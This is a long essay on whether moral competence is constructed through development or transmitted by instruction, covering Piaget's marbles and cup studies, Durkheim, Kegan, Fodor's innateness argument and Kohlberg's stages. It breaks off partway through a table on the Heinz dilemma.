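# How moral competence is acquired: construction through development and transmission by instruction

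## What moral competence is, and two accounts of how people come to have it

Plato's *Meno* opens with Meno, a visitor to Athens, asking Socrates whether people come to have virtue by teaching, by practice, by nature, or in some other way. Plato wrote the dialogue around 385 BCE, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno*. Psychologists and teachers have since taken over the question from philosophers, and their answers still fall roughly into Meno's categories. Most of the modern argument is between two views. One is that other people pass morality on to a child through instruction, example, reward and practice. The other is that a child has to work it out herself, rebuilding her way of thinking when it fails her in dealings with other people.

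Suppose six-year-old Anna promises her friend Tom that she will come over on Saturday and help him build a den. On Saturday another girl invites her to try a new trampoline, and Anna goes there instead. Tom waits all afternoon. That evening Anna's father tells her, "You promised Tom. You have to keep your promises."

If moral learning is transmission, Anna has now learned roughly what her father said. She holds his rule weakly at first and associates it with his displeasure. More corrections will strengthen it, as will seeing her parents keep their own promises. If moral learning is construction, his words are only part of the event, perhaps a minor part. Until now Anna has thought of a promise as something one says to please a friend, and by that standard nothing went wrong, since Tom was pleased when she said it. But Tom is angry, and she remembers being angry herself when he once let her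 down. Her idea of promising can't explain this. She has to replace it with one her father never told her, that a promise gives the other person something to count on.

What a child learns from a correction can differ from what the adult meant by it. Lawrence Kohlberg, a Harvard psychologist known for his theory that moral reasoning passes through six stages, gave an example in a 1971 talk, *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*. His son, then in second grade, did not want to be one of the "bad boys". To him, these were the boys who left their books lying about and got yelled at. The teacher presumably just wanted a tidy classroom. Kohlberg told the story to criticize teachers who indoctrinate without noticing, but the construction and transmission accounts could both explain it. Perhaps the boy interpreted the scolding through a way of thinking in which "bad" means "punished",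 or perhaps he accurately learned the association the classroom presented.

### Competence and performance

Moral competence is the ability to judge and act well for moral reasons, in new cases as well as familiar ones. Moral performance is giving the morally right answer or doing the right act, whatever produced it. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar contrast in 1965 between what speakers know of their language and what they do with it on a given occasion. Haas and colleagues (2026) adapted it to morality in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They define moral competence as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations, and they call producing appropriate outputs by itself "mere moral performance". The distinction applies equally well to a six-year-old. In Chomsky's case, slips and hesitations can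 hide what speakers know, but the concern in morality is that correct answers may make a learner seem much more competent than she is.

Competence has several parts, and a person can have some without the others. Anna may know only the verdict, that it was wrong to go to the trampoline. To grasp the reason, she has to understand that Tom waited because of what she said, well enough to explain it and to judge similar cases. She also has to notice what matters, because a child who does not realize that "see you Saturday, then" was a promise will not see that the rule applies. Finally, she has to be moved to act on this, since she could understand it all and still prefer the trampoline.

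Researchers divide moral competence in different ways. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, distinguish identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, attaching reasons to them, reaching a judgement, and recognising what information is missing. All of these are part of moral judgement. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of what language models can do, separates moral judgement from moral motivation (standing by one's stated principles under pressure) and implementation (carrying out a decision despite fear or opposition).

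Whether moral competence includes motivation is more than a question of wording. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current language models, however well they judge, lack moral competence in the strong sense that requires being capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The definition above leans towards this strong sense because it requires acting well as well as judging well. Someone who always judged correctly but never cared would have only part of moral competence, and interviews and questionnaires provide evidence about that part.

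Suppose that a week later Anna's father asks whether it was wrong to leave Tom waiting. She says yes, and the next Saturday she turns up where she said she would. Her answer and her conduct are both right, but they would be the same whether she understood that Tom was counting on her or had learned only that broken promises make her father cross. To find out which, one needs a case where the two would lead her to act differently. If Tom rings to say he would rather go swimming, a child who understands promising knows that she no longer has to go to his house, while a child with the bare rule may insist on going. The two children might also act differently if, on the way there, they found a small boy who had fallen off his bicycle, with no adult in sight.

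Even these cases provide limited evidence, because a careful father could have added clauses for friends who change their minds and for emergencies, and a long enough set of instructions will cover any fixed list of questions. Asking for reasons helps, but Anna can learn reasons by heart too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), following Haas and colleagues, calls this the "facsimile problem": a system may reproduce the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Better evidence comes from many cases that nobody has prepared the learner for.

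Wrong answers are also unreliable evidence of competence. Anna may have understood her promise when she broke it but wanted the trampoline more, or she may be too shy to explain herself to an adult. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies Chomsky's distinction to machines and says that passing or failing a single test does not prove whether a capacity is present.

### Construction and transmission

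In transmission, people acquire moral beliefs, rules or dispositions from others who already have them, through telling, example, reward, practice or immersion in a culture. In construction, people reorganise their own thinking and so reach an understanding that was not present in what they were told or shown.

Because of the last clause, no single item can be acquired both ways. For any one thing that Anna now has, such as the idea that a promise gives Tom something to count on, the test is whether it was already in what other people told or showed her. If it was, and she got it from them, she acquired it by transmission. If it was not, and she reached it by rearranging how she thinks, she constructed it. A person can acquire different items in different ways, and probably everyone does. Anna may have the rule from her father and the reason from her trouble with Tom. The question therefore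 applies to each item separately, and people who make sweeping claims that morality "is" constructed or "is" transmitted usually skip this step. The two definitions also don't cover everything. Inborn moral knowledge, if there is any, would fit neither, and the same may be true of a conclusion that a child draws from evidence without changing how she thinks.

Some common practices, such as explanation, are hard to classify as either construction or transmission. If Anna's father says, "Tom waited all afternoon because you told him you would come," he has told her the reason, but the two camps dispute whether what he told her also contained the understanding. Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist who usually stands for transmission in this debate, held that "To teach morality is neither to preach nor to indoctrinate; it is to explain." Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's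 Revolutionary Ideas*, quote the line in their account of how Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist of child development, presented himself as Durkheim's opposite. Piaget rejected the idea that a schoolmaster should impose rules on children or even "reveal" them. But Durkheim also wanted the child to accept society's rules freely, and Kohlberg came to think that Piaget had attacked something of a caricature.

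Kohlberg himself moved towards a position between the two accounts. In the late 1970s, after working in schools, he wrote that a teacher has to be a "socializer" who teaches particular values and conduct. He had earlier considered such advocacy illegitimate, but now accepted it if students helped make and uphold the rules. Snarey and Samuelson describe the result as a synthesis, in which the group passes on moral content while the child's reasoning develops. In the terms above, the group transmits verdicts and the child constructs structure, the way a person organises moral considerations.

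The definitions are hardest to apply to a teaching method from the construction side. Kohlberg recommended letting children hear reasoning slightly more advanced than their own. A child who then starts to reason that way has been shown the result, so by the strict definition she may have learned it from others rather than constructed it. A constructionist will answer that she could not have used it until conflicts in her own thinking gave her a reason to. That may well be right, but it is an empirical claim that needs testing.

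### Three views of the teacher's job

Meno's list also included nature, and in *Development as the Aim of Education*, Kohlberg and Rochelle Mayer (1972) accordingly sorted Western thinking about education into three streams: romantic, cultural transmission and progressive. They found that each rested on a view of how a mind grows.

Kohlberg and Mayer traced the romantic view from Rousseau to the followers of Freud and of the child psychologist Arnold Gesell. It compares a child's development to the growth of a plant. Good capacities unfold from within, and the surroundings feed or stunt them without giving them their form. The teacher's job is mainly to protect this growth by allowing the child enough freedom for what is good in her to come out, keeping what is bad under control, and not drilling her in other people's ideas. Kohlberg and Mayer's example was Summerhill, A. S. Neill's school.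 A romantic would probably worry less about Anna's promise than about her father's lecture. John Dewey, the American philosopher of education, had already objected to unfolding theories in *Preparation, Unfolding, and Formal Discipline*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*. He thought their defenders undermined their own idea of development by fixing the goal in advance and treating all of life before it as a mere approach.

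In the cultural transmission account, the mind is like a wax tablet that takes impressions, or a machine such as a telephone exchange or a computer. Kohlberg and Mayer group the old academic school with the behaviourists, despite their different teaching methods, because both assume that the child takes in from outside what the culture already contains. The teacher's job is to pass on the culture's knowledge and rules directly. A behaviourist teacher breaks the desired conduct into separate responses, has the child repeat them and rewards the correct ones, so Anna would get praise on the Saturdays when she turns up.

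Kohlberg and Mayer themselves held the progressive position, which they took from Dewey and Piaget. They pictured development as a conversation in which people revise their ideas by applying them to particular cases and meeting someone who disagrees. Mature thinking, on this view, develops through the interaction between child and surroundings and is not a copy of either. Rewards alone cannot produce it, because the child interprets them through the thinking she already has. The teacher therefore finds out how the child reasons now and gives her real problems that this reasoning cannot quite solve. This kind of mismatch drives what Piaget called equilibration. The teacher also encourages genuine disagreement among the children and lets them hear reasoning one step ahead of theirs. Anna's father, if he took this advice, might ask her what Tom had expected to happen on Saturday or, better still,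 let Tom tell her.

Kohlberg and Mayer drew up this classification to recommend the third position, and this biases their description of the others. Few defenders of transmission, for example, would recognise themselves in the wax tablet. Kohlberg and Mayer called the streams ideologies because each combines a theory of how children learn with a view of what education ought to achieve, and they argued that the theory alone cannot justify the view. Their distinction between growth on a timetable and development through interaction is useful whether or not one accepts their recommendation, because people easily confuse the two when both can involve stages. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, Piaget's and Kohlberg's approach won credibility by giving up the older belief that age and physiology determine even sophisticated moral reasoning.

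### Four tests

The three views lead to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| Test | Unfolding from within | Cultural transmission | Development through interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order: do children everywhere reach the same understandings in the same sequence? | Yes, on a timetable that follows age | Only where adults teach in the same order | Yes, but experience changes the pace |
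| Resistance to being taught ahead: do lessons far beyond the child's present reasoning fail? | Yes, until she is old enough | Not if the lesson is clear and the practice sufficient | Yes, unless the lesson is about one step ahead |
| Transfer: does she handle cases unlike those she met in teaching? | Yes, once the capacity has matured | As far as the new case falls under what she learned | Yes, because she applies a way of thinking |
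| Independence: do her views depart from her teacher's? | Often | Seldom, and she takes over the teacher's mistakes | On principles, yes; on particular rules, less |

A fixed order of stages is only limited evidence that children construct their moral competence. Kohlberg and Mayer held that culture can speed up, slow down or halt a child's progress through the stages but cannot rearrange them. This counts against transmission only if adults teach in varying orders, and most parents presumably teach simple prohibitions before exceptions. Some sequences are also logically necessary. A child must understand what a promise is before she can understand how someone could be released from one, however she acquired the idea. Nor does a fixed order show whether development depends on interaction or maturation. To distinguish the two, Kohlberg and Mayer pointed to enrichment. If development depends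 on interaction, wider and more varied experience should speed it up. On a maturation theory, severe deprivation may slow a child down, but extra stimulation need not speed her up.

Any theory predicts that small children will fail to learn lessons beyond their current understanding, so how they fail matters more than the fact that they fail. Suppose Anna's father explains that promises sustain the trust that society depends on. If she says the next day that you must keep promises or people will shout at you, she has translated the lesson into reasoning she already had, as a constructionist would expect. If she has only forgotten half of it, we learn nothing about how moral understanding grows.

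In a typical behaviourist experiment, the experimenter rewards a withdrawn preschool child for playing with others, then stops the rewards and watches the child withdraw again, which shows that the learning is reversible. Kohlberg and Mayer objected that a change so easily undone cannot be a real aim of education. This is a fair objection to that procedure, but transmission can teach much more than this. A general rule covers cases its teacher never thought of, and a child who has watched people keep and break many promises may cope with the next one without reorganising how they think. Transfer is evidence for construction only when the new case lies outside what the rule and the examples already cover, which takes some care to establish.

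Kohlberg concluded that children's basic values do not come from their parents, again citing his son as evidence. At four, the boy refused to eat meat because it is bad to kill animals. His parents argued for a difference between justified and unjustified killing, but he held out for six months. The episode shows that the boy had not adopted his parents' view of meat, but it does not show where he got his own. Someone had very likely told him that killing is bad, and he may only have applied the rule more literally than they did. A proper test would compare children whose teachers disagree, track whom else the children listen to, and record their reasons as well as their verdicts.

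Kohlberg also allowed that social surroundings directly produce specific beliefs, such as the belief that eating pork is wrong. He denied only that they produce basic principles, such as considering other people's welfare. This makes his claim harder to refute. A child who shares her parents' view of pork is not evidence against it, nor is a child who shares their concern for welfare, since Kohlberg expected every child who matured far enough to develop that concern. A culture whose children grow up to hold different basic principles, while reasoning as maturely as people elsewhere, would count against him.

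## Construction: how a learner builds an understanding that nobody handed over

Kohlberg believed that children do not get their basic principles from their parents, so he needed another explanation of how they acquire them. He relied on equilibration, a mechanism Piaget had proposed. When a child meets a case that her way of thinking cannot handle, she reorganises her thinking until it can.

### How equilibration works

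According to Piaget, children constantly assimilate, fitting a new case into a way of thinking they already have, and accommodate, changing that way of thinking to fit the case. A baby assimilates when she puts every object within reach into her mouth, and she accommodates when she changes how she sucks to cope with a wooden brick. Small adjustments like this are usually enough, and equilibration matters most when they aren't.

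Anna assimilates when she fits "I'll come on Saturday" into her idea that promises are for pleasing friends. The idea works well enough until Tom gets angry.

In *The Equilibration of Cognitive Structures* (1975), Piaget distinguished three ways of responding to such a disturbance. Anna can ignore it and decide that Tom is in a bad mood. She can add an exception to her idea that promises are for pleasing people: Tom gets cross if you don't turn up, so with Tom you had better turn up. The exception fits what happened, but she will be just as surprised when her grandmother is hurt that a promised phone call never came. Or she can change the idea itself. If she sees a promise as giving Tom something to count on, she can understand that he kept his Saturday free because of her, and she would expect him to be angry when she didn't come.

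With the new idea, she can also work out what to do in situations her father never mentioned. Suppose she learns on Friday that her family is going away for the weekend. She can now see that she should ring Tom at once so that he can make other plans, whereas under her old idea ringing him would be a mistake because the news will upset him. She doesn't have to throw the old idea away, because promises do please people and she can now explain why.

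Piaget's account is better at describing such a change afterwards than at predicting it. It does little to explain why one child reorganises an idea when another only patches it, and if Anna carries on as before, a follower of Piaget can always reply that Tom's anger did not disturb her enough. The account also leaves a gap between noticing a problem and solving it. Anna can tell from Tom's anger that something is wrong with her idea of promising, but not what to replace it with.

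### Marbles and broken cups

Piaget studied moral thinking long before he worked out equilibration in detail. His main work on it is *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), written with seven collaborators in Switzerland. He began with marbles because boys taught each other the game with hardly any help from adults. The interviewers questioned about twenty boys between four and thirteen. They gave each boy some marbles, claimed to have forgotten how to play, and asked him to teach them. Then they asked him to make up a new rule, and whether the other boys would accept it and it would be fair. They also asked whether the boys' fathers had always played this way and who had first made the rules.

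The youngest boys simply handled the marbles. Slightly older ones copied bits of the game but played more or less side by side, and could all win at once. From about seven or eight they tried to beat each other and wanted common rules, though they gave different versions when questioned separately. By eleven or twelve they knew the whole code and enjoyed arguing over it.

The boys' beliefs about the rules changed more slowly. Until nine or ten, most of them thought that the rules came from adults or from God and that nobody could change them. The education site MoralEdK12 quotes Ben, aged ten, rejecting a made-up rule: "A fair rule is one that is in the game." Older boys thought that players could change a rule if everyone agreed. Yet the boys who thought the rules were fixed broke them constantly, while those who thought they could be changed followed them. Piaget concluded that children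 can greatly respect a rule imposed from outside without it having much effect on what they do. He also found that six- and seven-year-olds called hitting back naughty but did it all the time.

The cups come from his study of blame. An interviewer told a child two stories, had her repeat them, and asked whether the two boys were equally naughty or one was worse. In one story, John is called to dinner, opens the dining-room door, and knocks over a tray of fifteen cups that he could not have known was behind it. In the other, Henry climbs up to take jam from the cupboard while his mother is out, and knocks down one cup. The children were mostly between six and ten. Many of the younger ones thought John was naughtier because he had broken more cups, while the older ones tended to choose Henry. Both kinds of answer turned up across these ages, sometimes from the same child, but the children who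 judged by damage were seven on average and those who judged by motive were nine. He found a similar pattern with lies. Some young children thought it was worse to say you had seen a dog as big as a cow than to make up a good mark at school, because no dog is that big.

Piaget put this down to what he called moral realism, the habit of treating rules as part of the physical world. Until seven or eight, he thought, children do not separate laws of nature from commands. They think the sun stays away at night because it "is not allowed" out. To them, saying something false is lying whether or not you knew it was false, just as tripping makes you fall whether or not you were careless. He thought parents made this worse by giving orders a child cannot see the point of. He admitted that he had no systematic evidence about ordinary parents. He relied on novels, psychoanalysis and families he had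 watched on trains on Sunday evenings, where he was struck by the "psychological inanity of what goes on".

The cup stories are a poor test of whether children can use intentions. One boy does fifteen times as much damage as the other, so a child who cares about both motive and damage could reasonably be unable to choose between them. Neither boy means to break anything, though Henry does mean to steal jam. The child also has to remember both stories and work out the motives for herself, whereas the storyteller states the damage outright.

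Sharon Nelson (1980) removed most of these problems in *Factors Influencing Young Children's Use of Motives and Outcomes as Moral Criteria*. She told three-year-olds and seven-year-olds one story at a time. In each story, a boy throws a ball to a friend, either to play with him or because he is angry and wants to hit him. The friend either catches the ball or is hit on the head and cries. Some of the children also saw drawings that made the motive clear. Even the three-year-olds judged the boy by both his motive and the outcome, though they often judged him bad if either one was bad.

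So Piaget's subjects could probably have used intentions much earlier than their answers suggested, but that does not make the whole age trend an artefact. Cushman, Sheketoff, Wharton and Carey (2013), in *The Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgment*, tested four- to eight-year-olds with accidental harms and failed attempts to harm. Older children gave intention more weight, and this shift came earlier in judging how naughty someone was than in judging how much punishment he deserved. Cushman and colleagues argued from this order that children reorganise their moral concepts, and that better memory or a better grasp of other minds does not fully explain the change. If they are right, Piaget found a real change but misdescribed it, because small children already consider both outcomes and intentions, and the way they combine them changes with age.

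### Why Piaget thought authority could not produce autonomy

Piaget accepted more of the transmission account than people tend to remember. He agreed with Durkheim that moral rules are not inborn and that children get them from their elders. But he thought transmission could produce no more than heteronomy, in which a child treats a rule as binding because an authority laid it down. It could not produce autonomy, in which she treats the rule as binding because she sees the reason for it.

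1. A child is autonomous when she regards some ideal as necessary, whatever pressure other people put on her.
2. A child on her own would never get there. She has impulses of jealousy and sympathy but no rules.
3. She must therefore get there through her relations with others, which rest either on one-sided respect, as for a parent, or on mutual respect, as between equals.
4. One-sided respect makes a command binding because of who gave it. Even if the command is just, the child is obeying a person.
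5. Equals cannot settle a dispute by command. Each has to compare her own view with the other's and look for a rule that both can accept, so each comes to see the reason for it.
6. Autonomy therefore comes from cooperation among equals.

Piaget's definition of autonomy is demanding, and he thought a great many adults failed to meet it. His claim about the solitary child is plausible, though nobody is going to test it by raising a child alone. He had noticed babies of eight to twelve months raging when another child sat on their mother's knee, and one-year-olds handing over their toys. He saw in this behavior only a "capricious alternation" between selfishness and sympathy.

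The division of relationships into two kinds is much shakier. Piaget himself said that an adult who treats a child as an equal, and teaches more by example than by precept, has an enormous influence on her sense of justice. He also observed that among young children, the authority of older ones often overrides equality. Anna's father can discuss the den with her, and a nine-year-old can boss her about. If what matters is whether people give each other reasons, adults can do this with children too, which weakens the case for peers in particular.

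The argument then depends on whether one-sided respect can lead only to heteronomy. Piaget's interviews on justice seem to support him. Up to the age of seven or eight, children mostly considered an adult's commands just. From about eight to eleven they put equality first, and later they began to allow for people's circumstances. More than three-quarters of the under-eights believed that nature punishes wrongdoing. But even the youngest objected when an adult punished someone for something he had not done. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues later found that preschool children think hitting is wrong even if a teacher permits it, but readily let a teacher change a rule about where to sit. The same adults had taught these children both kinds of rule, so the children cannot have been relying on respect for authority alone.

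Piaget also described an intermediate phase, when a child decides that lying would be wrong even if nobody punished it. He thought her intelligence had generalised from the rules she had received, and he called the result only half autonomous because the rule still came from outside. But where a belief came from does not settle why someone holds it now. A pupil may accept a theorem because the teacher says so and understand the proof a year later. Piaget's argument does not rule out that a child could likewise be taught to keep promises and later understand why she should.

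He had an intriguing comparison between age groups to support the benefits of cooperation, but no experiment. Groups of five- to seven-year-olds had no clear structure, and the children imitated each other and deferred to their elders. By ten to twelve, children had laws, referees and a strong sense of loyalty, argued things out, and cared more about equality. But the older children had also spent five more years with parents and teachers, and they could remember and reason better. Separating these causes would require giving some children more practice in cooperation than others, as the later discussion experiments tried to do.

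One remark from the interviews is better evidence of construction than the age tables. A ten-year-old put forgiveness above revenge because "there is no end" to revenge. Piaget took this as reciprocity correcting itself: the boy starts from giving back what he gets, asks what would happen if everyone kept doing so, and sees that the practice can't be sustained. This is a good description of how a child might reach a principle that was not in the rule he began with. But a ten-year-old in Switzerland in the 1920s had presumably also heard sermons, so instruction may have shaped his answer too.

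Overall, the evidence supports Piaget's more cautious claim that adult authority is not enough by itself to create a sense of justice. It does not show that authority hinders its development, or that only equals can provide what authority lacks.

### Durkheim's alternative

Durkheim would have accepted the cautious statement too. In *Moral Education*, lectures he gave in Paris in 1902 and 1903 that were published posthumously in 1925, he named three elements of morality. The first is discipline, which combines regular habits with respect for an authority above oneself. The second is attachment to social groups, because he thought moral conduct always aims at something larger than the individual. The third is autonomy, which for him meant understanding why the rules are as they are and accepting them freely. He compared this to science, where someone who understands a law of nature accepts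 it because she sees that it is true, and does not feel defeated by it.

Durkheim therefore wants Anna to understand why she should keep promises, much as Piaget does, but by another route. Her teacher first insists that she keep them, speaking for society much like a priest speaks for God. If she breaks one, the teacher shows disapproval, mainly to show the class that the rule still stands (Durkheim opposed beating children). When she is old enough, the teacher explains what promises do for people who have to live together. Durkheim thought that without the early authority, Anna would have no sense of obligation for the teacher to explain, because a child doesn't feel bound by a rule she feels free to renegotiate.

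Piaget replied that Durkheim had overlooked the societies that children form themselves. Marbles is a good counterexample to the idea that obligation must come from adult society, because the boys had binding rules that no adult enforced. But the younger boys had learned the game from older boys they admired, and the game predated them all. That looks a lot like Durkheim's account on a smaller scale. Equals who argue about a rule also need a rule to start from, and they have usually learned it from someone else.

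Piaget and Durkheim differ most over what an autonomous person can do with a rule she disagrees with. In Piaget's account she and her equals can change it, whereas in Durkheim's she has understood and accepted it, which is worrying if the society is unjust. Durkheim saw this problem, and argued elsewhere that Socrates understood the morality his society needed better than his judges did. This allows a reformer to be right about where her society is heading, but it is less clear whether she can be right in opposing its morality altogether.

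Neither Durkheim nor Piaget compared children brought up in the two ways, so their dispute is mostly about interpretation. Durkheim can say that the teacher's explanation gave Anna her reason, while Piaget can say that she understood the explanation only because of her quarrel with Tom.

### Adding information and changing the form of knowing

Choosing between these readings depends on whether Anna ends up with more knowledge or with a different way of knowing. Robert Kegan, a Harvard psychologist of adult development, built his theory around this distinction. His chapter *What “form” transforms?*, first published in 2000, contrasts informative learning, which adds new content to a person's existing way of knowing, with transformative learning, which changes the way of knowing itself. Anna's learning is informative if she finds out that promises to grandparents count too, and transformative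 if she stops thinking of promises as a way to please people.

Kegan explained the change of form by distinguishing what a person is subject to from what is object for her. *Self-Authorship Theory*, a teaching document from the University of Tennessee Health Science Center (UTHSC), gives his 1994 definitions. People are subject to whatever they are "identified with, tied to, fused with or embedded in", so they cannot examine it. Something is object when they can reflect on it, take responsibility for it and relate it to other things. People develop when what they were subject to becomes object for them.

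Anna heads for the trampoline without considering her wish to jump. In Kegan's terms, she is subject to that wish. Once she can think "I really want to go, but Tom is waiting", the wish has become an object she can weigh. At fifteen she may be subject to something larger. When a close friend asks her to promise to lie to her parents, she agrees without a thought, because being a good friend is who she is. If she later asks what a friend may fairly demand, she has made the friendship itself an object, though she still values it.

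Ignelzi (2021), in *Meaning-Making in the Learning and Teaching Process*, places Kegan in the same tradition as Piaget and Kohlberg, and uses interviews to show how college teachers might support such changes. Kegan mainly adds to equilibration by explaining why reorganising is hard. Anna can't revise an idea she has never noticed she has. His distinction also suggests checking whether a learner can now examine something that used to guide her actions without her noticing. Interviews are a weak way to find out, though, because a child can learn to say "I was being selfish" without having made that change. The two kinds of learning may also differ only in degree. Enough new information about what waiting was like for Tom could produce a change that looks, from outside, just like a new form of knowing.

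### Fodor's objection

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that nobody could learn a new form of knowing. He made the argument to Piaget in person in October 1975, at a meeting that brought Piaget and Chomsky together at Royaumont Abbey, near Paris. Fodor said that people can never learn their way from a weaker set of concepts to a stronger one.

According to the linguist's blog post *Fodor on Concepts* (2013), Fodor distinguished theories of how people acquire concepts from theories of how they settle on beliefs, and thought that psychology had only the second kind. In a typical experiment, a subject sees coloured shapes and has to find out what a made-up word means. She guesses that it means "red and square", tries the guess on more shapes and finds that it works. But to make the guess, she must already be able to think of something as red and square, so the experiment gives her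 a new belief about what the word means, not a new concept.

Fodor claimed that all concept learning is like this. To learn what a promise is, Anna would have to form a hypothesis such as "a promise is what entitles the other person to count on me", and then confirm it. But she can form that hypothesis only if she already has the idea of entitling someone to count on her, and until she forms it, her trouble with Tom can't help her confirm it.

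Fodor's own example, cited in lecture notes from the University of Warwick, comes from logic. Propositional logic connects whole sentences with words such as "and", "or" and "not". First-order logic adds "all" and "some", and can express things that propositional logic cannot. Suppose a child at one stage can think only in propositional logic. To learn what "all" means, she would need a hypothesis about when sentences containing it are true, and she cannot state that hypothesis without "all" or something equally strong. So if the later stage really is stronger, she cannot reach it by learning. Fodor allowed that she might reach it without learning, through maturation or even a bump on the head.

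According to *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025), a paper written against him, his arguments imply that almost every concept in the English Wiktionary is innate, including *hippie*, *floss* and *carburetor*. By 2008 he had concluded that people cannot learn even compound concepts such as *purple accordion*. He had meanwhile moved away from saying that basic concepts are innate. His later view, quoted in the University of Warwick notes, was that acquiring one is something "our sort of brain tissue just does".

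Most people think Fodor's argument must have gone wrong somewhere, because it implies that the concept of a carburettor is innate, but they still have to say where. If Fodor was right, Anna did not construct her new idea of promising. She either had it all along or it grew in her, and in both cases it came by nature, Meno's third option.

### What the replies achieve

The most vulnerable premise is that learning a concept always means forming a hypothesis about it and confirming it. The chapter *Fodor and the innateness of all (Basic) concepts* attributes this view to Piaget as well. If he held it, Fodor's point that Piaget could not say where the hypotheses come from is very damaging. But equilibration does not have to work that way. Anna changes how she deals with Tom because she finds that her old way no longer works, without ever proposing a definition of promising.

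Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, and the psychologist Robert Campbell built their reply on this. Allen and Bickhard (2013) argue in *Stepping off the pendulum* that nativists and empiricists share a mistaken assumption about what representation is. If thinking consists of combining basic symbols that stand for things, it can never produce a new basic symbol, and Fodor is right. Bickhard and Campbell started from action instead. On their account, to represent something is, in the simplest case, to be ready for what will happen if one acts in a certain way. *Emergent Constructivism* (2011) adds that a learner who represents things in this way can combine what she has built before but is not limited to a fixed set of basic elements. She can also vary the whole organisation of her expectations, and even how she builds new ones.

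Bickhard added an argument from evolution. Earth once had no minds, and so no concepts. If new concepts can only come from old ones, evolution could not have produced the first ones. Since it evidently did, Fodor needs to explain why a child's development can't also produce new concepts. His argument doesn't explain this, because it assumes from the start that learning means testing hypotheses.

The action account explains the beginning of Anna's story well. She said she would come and expected Tom to stay friendly, and when he didn't, she could notice that her expectation had failed without having any idea of the right answer. The end of the story is harder to explain. If she tries one thing after another until the trouble stops, she may well settle on "turn up, or Tom shouts", which does stop it. But to understand promising, she has to see that she would have let Tom down even if he had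 been too polite to complain. Bickhard and Campbell answer that children develop a further level of knowing, from which they can examine their own dealings with others, much as Kegan's learner does. That may be how it happens, but it does not yet explain how a child gets from predicting what Tom will do to understanding what she owes him. Piaget himself thought trial and error was too weak to explain why some conclusions come to seem necessary.

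In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey proposed a more detailed mechanism, which she called bootstrapping. Her best-known example is counting. Small children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds with almost no meaning. Separately, they can keep track of up to three or four objects. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Then they notice that each word in the list stands for one more object than the word before, and extend this to the rest of the list. The words serve as placeholders, because children learn how they relate to each other before learning what they mean.

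Something similar could happen with promises, although Carey did not work out this case. Anna hears that people make, keep and break promises, and release each other from them. She can use these words in roughly the right order before she understands any of them. She can then connect them to her quarrel with Tom and the time he let her down.

Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap*, objected that the crucial step does not follow from what the child knows. Her experience with small numbers is equally compatible with a system that runs out and starts again at one. If she picks the right system, she must already have been able to think of it, which is Fodor's problem again. This objection is serious for Carey's claim that bootstrapping produces a stronger system of thought, but less serious for Carey's description of how children learn,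 since any learner who generalises goes beyond the evidence.

If Carey's description also holds for promising, children acquire the concept of a promise partly through transmission and partly through construction. Adults would supply the words and much of the pattern that connects them, and the child would work out what the pattern is about. Both Durkheim's teacher and Piaget's playmates would then contribute to the child's understanding.

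In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence argue that Fodor failed to show that learning is impossible, that his own biological alternative is unworkable, and that several general models of concept learning are promising. *The Neural Basis of Cognitive Development* (1997) questions whether a learner's capacities are fixed in advance, arguing that the problems a child faces help to build the cortex that deals with them. Fodor could call this growth rather than learning, but growth that depends on the problems the child faces is much closer to what Piaget meant than to a plant unfolding.

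A system can also be able to express something it does not yet contain. A programming language can express any program that anyone will ever write in it, but those programs are not already there. Perhaps Anna's mind could always have formed the idea of giving someone something to count on. She still had to form it, and if it was not in what her father told her or what Tom showed her, she constructed it in the sense that matters for moral learning. Fodor's argument challenges only the stronger claim that each stage of moral thinking differs in kind from the one before, not this modest kind of construction. Anyone who makes the stronger claim has to show that older children have a more powerful way of thinking and are not simply making better use of the one they had.

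## Stages: what they are, how they are measured and whether they exist

Kohlberg thought that moral thinking can pass through six stages between childhood and adulthood, each more powerful than the last. To show this, he needed evidence of more than change with age, since children also get taller without passing through stages of height.

Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, lists the conditions that Kohlberg took over from Piaget. Four of them define a sequence of stages:

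- The stages differ in kind. Reaching a new one takes a new way of thinking, as in Kegan's transformative learning, and not just more knowledge.
- They come in a fixed order. Nobody skips a stage or slides back to an earlier one.
- Each stage is a whole. Someone who reasons in one way about promises reasons in the same way about stealing and punishment.
- Each stage contains the last. People keep the insights they had before and fit them into a wider view.

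A process can meet some of these conditions but not others. A caterpillar turns into a chrysalis and then a butterfly, always in that order and with obvious differences in kind, but the butterfly does not keep the caterpillar's abilities and put them to better use. Kohlberg particularly needed the fourth condition because he denied that genes set the order of the stages, and so had to explain in some other way why people move through them in one direction. He proposed that each stage handles problems that the one before it could not. He also expected to find the same sequence in every culture.

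### Heinz and the druggist

For his 1958 doctoral thesis, Kohlberg interviewed 72 boys aged ten, thirteen and sixteen from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago. He gave them several stories to judge. The best known is about a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town has discovered a drug that might save her, but he charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Heinz can borrow only half of that. The druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

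The interviewer then asked why, whether Heinz had violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him. Kohlberg cared about the reasons rather than the verdict, because a person at any of the six stages can defend the theft.

| Stage | What makes an act right | Why Heinz should steal the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Authorities permit it and don't punish it | He asked first and didn't take anything big, so he won't be punished |
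| 2. Exchange | It serves one's interests or is a fair deal | His wife might return the favour some day |
| 3. Good relationships | It comes from good motives towards people one is close to | He loves her, and no husband should sit back and watch his wife die |
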